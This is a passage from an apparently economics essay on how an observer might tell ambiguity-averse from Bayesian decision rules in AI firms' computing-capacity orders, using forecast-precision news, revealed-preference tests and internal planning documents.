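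One comparison that could help separate these explanations uses decisions the company has to make anyway, such as whether to renew an expiring lease or give notice on a cancellable contract like Anthropic's with SpaceXAI. A Bayesian company delayed mainly by fees should respond to news when it can change course cheaply, but a maxmin company wouldn't respond while its range included the threshold, even with no adjustment costs.

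The other comparison is between the order sizes that the two companies stick to. In the example, a maxmin company keeps its order at 2, which leaves it equally well off whether demand is fast or slow. Adjustment costs can keep a Bayesian company at whatever it ordered last. But to use this difference, an observer would have to estimate the company's loss of position.

### News that narrows the range

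A clearer test would use news that makes forecasts more precise without making them more optimistic. For example, a company's range of probabilities for fast demand might narrow while its midpoint stays at 60%.

| Range | Risk-neutral Bayesian | Risk-averse Bayesian, coefficient 1 | Smooth, α = 1 | Minimax regret, using the range | Risk-neutral maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–90% | 5 | 2.20 | 2.58 | 3.67 | 2 |
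| 45–75% | 5 | 2.20 | 4.68 | 4.33 | 2 |
| 52–68% | 5 | 2.20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither Bayesian company changes its order, because only the average probability matters to it. The others order more. If the midpoint were 45%, the effect would reverse. A maxmin company would order 2 when the range was 20% to 70%, then cut its order to 1 when the range narrowed to 42% to 48%. So if a company cuts its order after learning more, even though its central forecast hasn't changed, it is behaving as ambiguity aversion predicts for a doubtful company with a position to lose.

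The multiplier company's order doesn't change either, as long as θ stays at 1. More precise information might lead the company to trust its reference model more and so raise θ. If it raised θ to 5, its order would rise from 2.20 to 3.01.

For this test, the observer needs several people's probabilities for one fixed event, such as AI revenue passing a stated level by a stated date. Forecasts of the amount of demand would not work, because narrowing them reduces ordinary risk, and a risk-averse Bayesian company can respond to that too. Suppose such a company thinks demand is equally likely to be 1 or 5 and orders 2. If it then learns that demand will be exactly 3, it orders 3, although average demand hasn't changed.

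Even then, forecasters might come to agree while the company's doubts remain. Asking its executives the six betting questions before and after the news would be a better check. With the simple set of priors described earlier, a maxmin executive's two indices should fall together if her range of priors has narrowed.

The option to wait causes another problem, because a Bayesian company that expects to learn more may put off part of its order until the doubt is gone, even though its average probability is the same. Observers should therefore focus on orders the company can't postpone, for example because a supplier's offer is about to expire. Such orders would be rare, and news that changes only the precision of a forecast is probably even rarer.

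### Why one company's orders have little power

Economists have general methods for testing whether a series of choices fits a rule. *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) introduces one called Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains, which doesn't require the researcher to guess the shape of a person's utility function.

Suppose a person divides her money between two assets, each of which pays out in only one of two states. She chooses payoffs of (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) at three different sets of prices. Each choice implies that she liked it at least as much as everything else she could afford, which is an infinite number of comparisons. The method reduces them to a finite number:

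1. List every payoff that appears in her choices, and add zero. Here that gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.
2. Form a grid from all 36 pairs of these payoffs.
3. Look for utilities, rising with the payoff, that make each choice better than the other affordable pairs on the grid.

If the odds are known and some set of utilities fits all of a decision-maker's choices, an expected-utility maximiser could have made those choices. If no set fits, no increasing utility function can explain them. Researchers can adapt the test to choices with unknown odds and to the maxmin rule.

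The power of such a test is the chance that it rejects a rule when the choices were made in some other way. In a working paper, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) analyse an experiment in which 93 Berkeley students each made 50 choices with known odds. If students could waste up to 10% of their budget on each choice, 75 were consistent with maximising some utility function and 48 with maximising expected utility. Simulated students who chose at random almost never passed even the looser test, for maximising some utility function, so that test had high power with 50 choices.

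A company might place only a few very large orders over several years. AI news arrives all the time, so an observer has to allow the company's beliefs to change between orders. But if the probability can differ for each order, a Bayesian could have placed any series of orders, and the test can never reject the Bayesian rule. In the capacity example, a Bayesian with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would order 2 at a probability of 50% and 3 at 88%, so one that became more confident and then less could order 2, 3 and then 2.

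Even with stronger assumptions, an observer would need many reviews to tell the two kinds of company apart. Suppose the observer gives equal odds to two explanations for an unchanging order. A maxmin company would keep the order at every review, while a Bayesian company with costly contracts would keep it 70% of the time. After three reviews without a change, the chance that the company is maxmin rises to 74%. It takes nine reviews to pass 95%. At two reviews a year, that would take four and a half years, and the company's managers, finances and range of probabilities would all probably change in that time.

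Pooling several companies would give more orders, but the companies may use different rules, and their orders are not independent when one of them is a large customer of the others. Smaller decisions seem more promising. A company that rents computing capacity by the week at changing prices might make dozens of choices in a few months, while its beliefs stay fairly steady. Its planners could also say what they would order at each of 50 combinations of prices, as the students did, although their answers might not match what they would do with real money.

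A company could fail the expected-utility test without being averse to ambiguity. In the same experiment, 46 of the students knew the odds, which were one third and two thirds, so ambiguity couldn't explain their choices. Fifteen of them failed the expected-utility test but passed a test for a rule that distorts known probabilities. Researchers testing a company would need a comparison with known odds, which the lottery tickets provide in the betting test.

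### Planning documents

A company makes few large orders, so the documents its managers used to choose them may be more informative than the orders themselves. Ambiguity-averse and Bayesian decision rules need different inputs, which should appear in those documents.

| Rule | What a planning paper should contain | Another reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Cases with probabilities that add up to 100%, and an average across them | Accounting staff use probability-weighted cash flows to value assets |
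| Maxmin | A range of probabilities, and each option's worst average result over that range | Lenders ask for stress tests |
| Multiplier or smooth | One main forecast with a penalty for errors in it, or several forecasts with weights | Staff compare models as a routine check |
| Minimax regret | A table of how far each option falls short of the best one in every case | Managers want a simple way to present the choice |

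A worst-case limit is especially easy to misread as ambiguity aversion, because a Bayesian company that could go bankrupt may set one too. The observer would have to check whether the limit changes when the bad case becomes less likely. A Bayesian company might then accept a larger order, while one that looked only at the worst scenario would not.

Comparing several papers from the same month may reveal more. A Bayesian company should use the same probability of fast demand when deciding whether to build a data centre and when deciding whether to let a rival take a supply contract. A maxmin company might use 20% in its paper on a large order and 70% in its paper on a small one. But office politics could produce the same pattern, because the team that wants the data centre has a reason to forecast high demand and the team that has to pay for it has a reason to forecast low demand.

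Most of these papers are private. A prospectus such as Anthropic's discloses commitments and cancellation rights, but it doesn't need to include the calculations behind them. Lawsuits can make emails, forecasts and drafts public, though lawyers choose the extracts that help their side. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect company records. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited these requests to formal records, such as minutes and materials directors received. Those may include the final recommendation but not the versions managers discarded.

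The final version may also have been written to justify a decision the chief executive had already made. In the capacity example, a manager who knows the company will order 5 can write down a 55% chance of fast demand, and a risk-neutral Bayesian calculation will support the order. If the analysis had given 45%, the manager could raise the estimate by ten points, and few directors could object.

Dates and drafts are the best evidence of whether a forecast guided a decision or was written later to justify it. A forecast is more convincing if the managers finished it before they began negotiating with suppliers, used the same figures for hiring and borrowing, and changed their order when the figures changed. Internal records of rejected projects can also show whether the stated rule ever stopped the company from doing something its leaders wanted.
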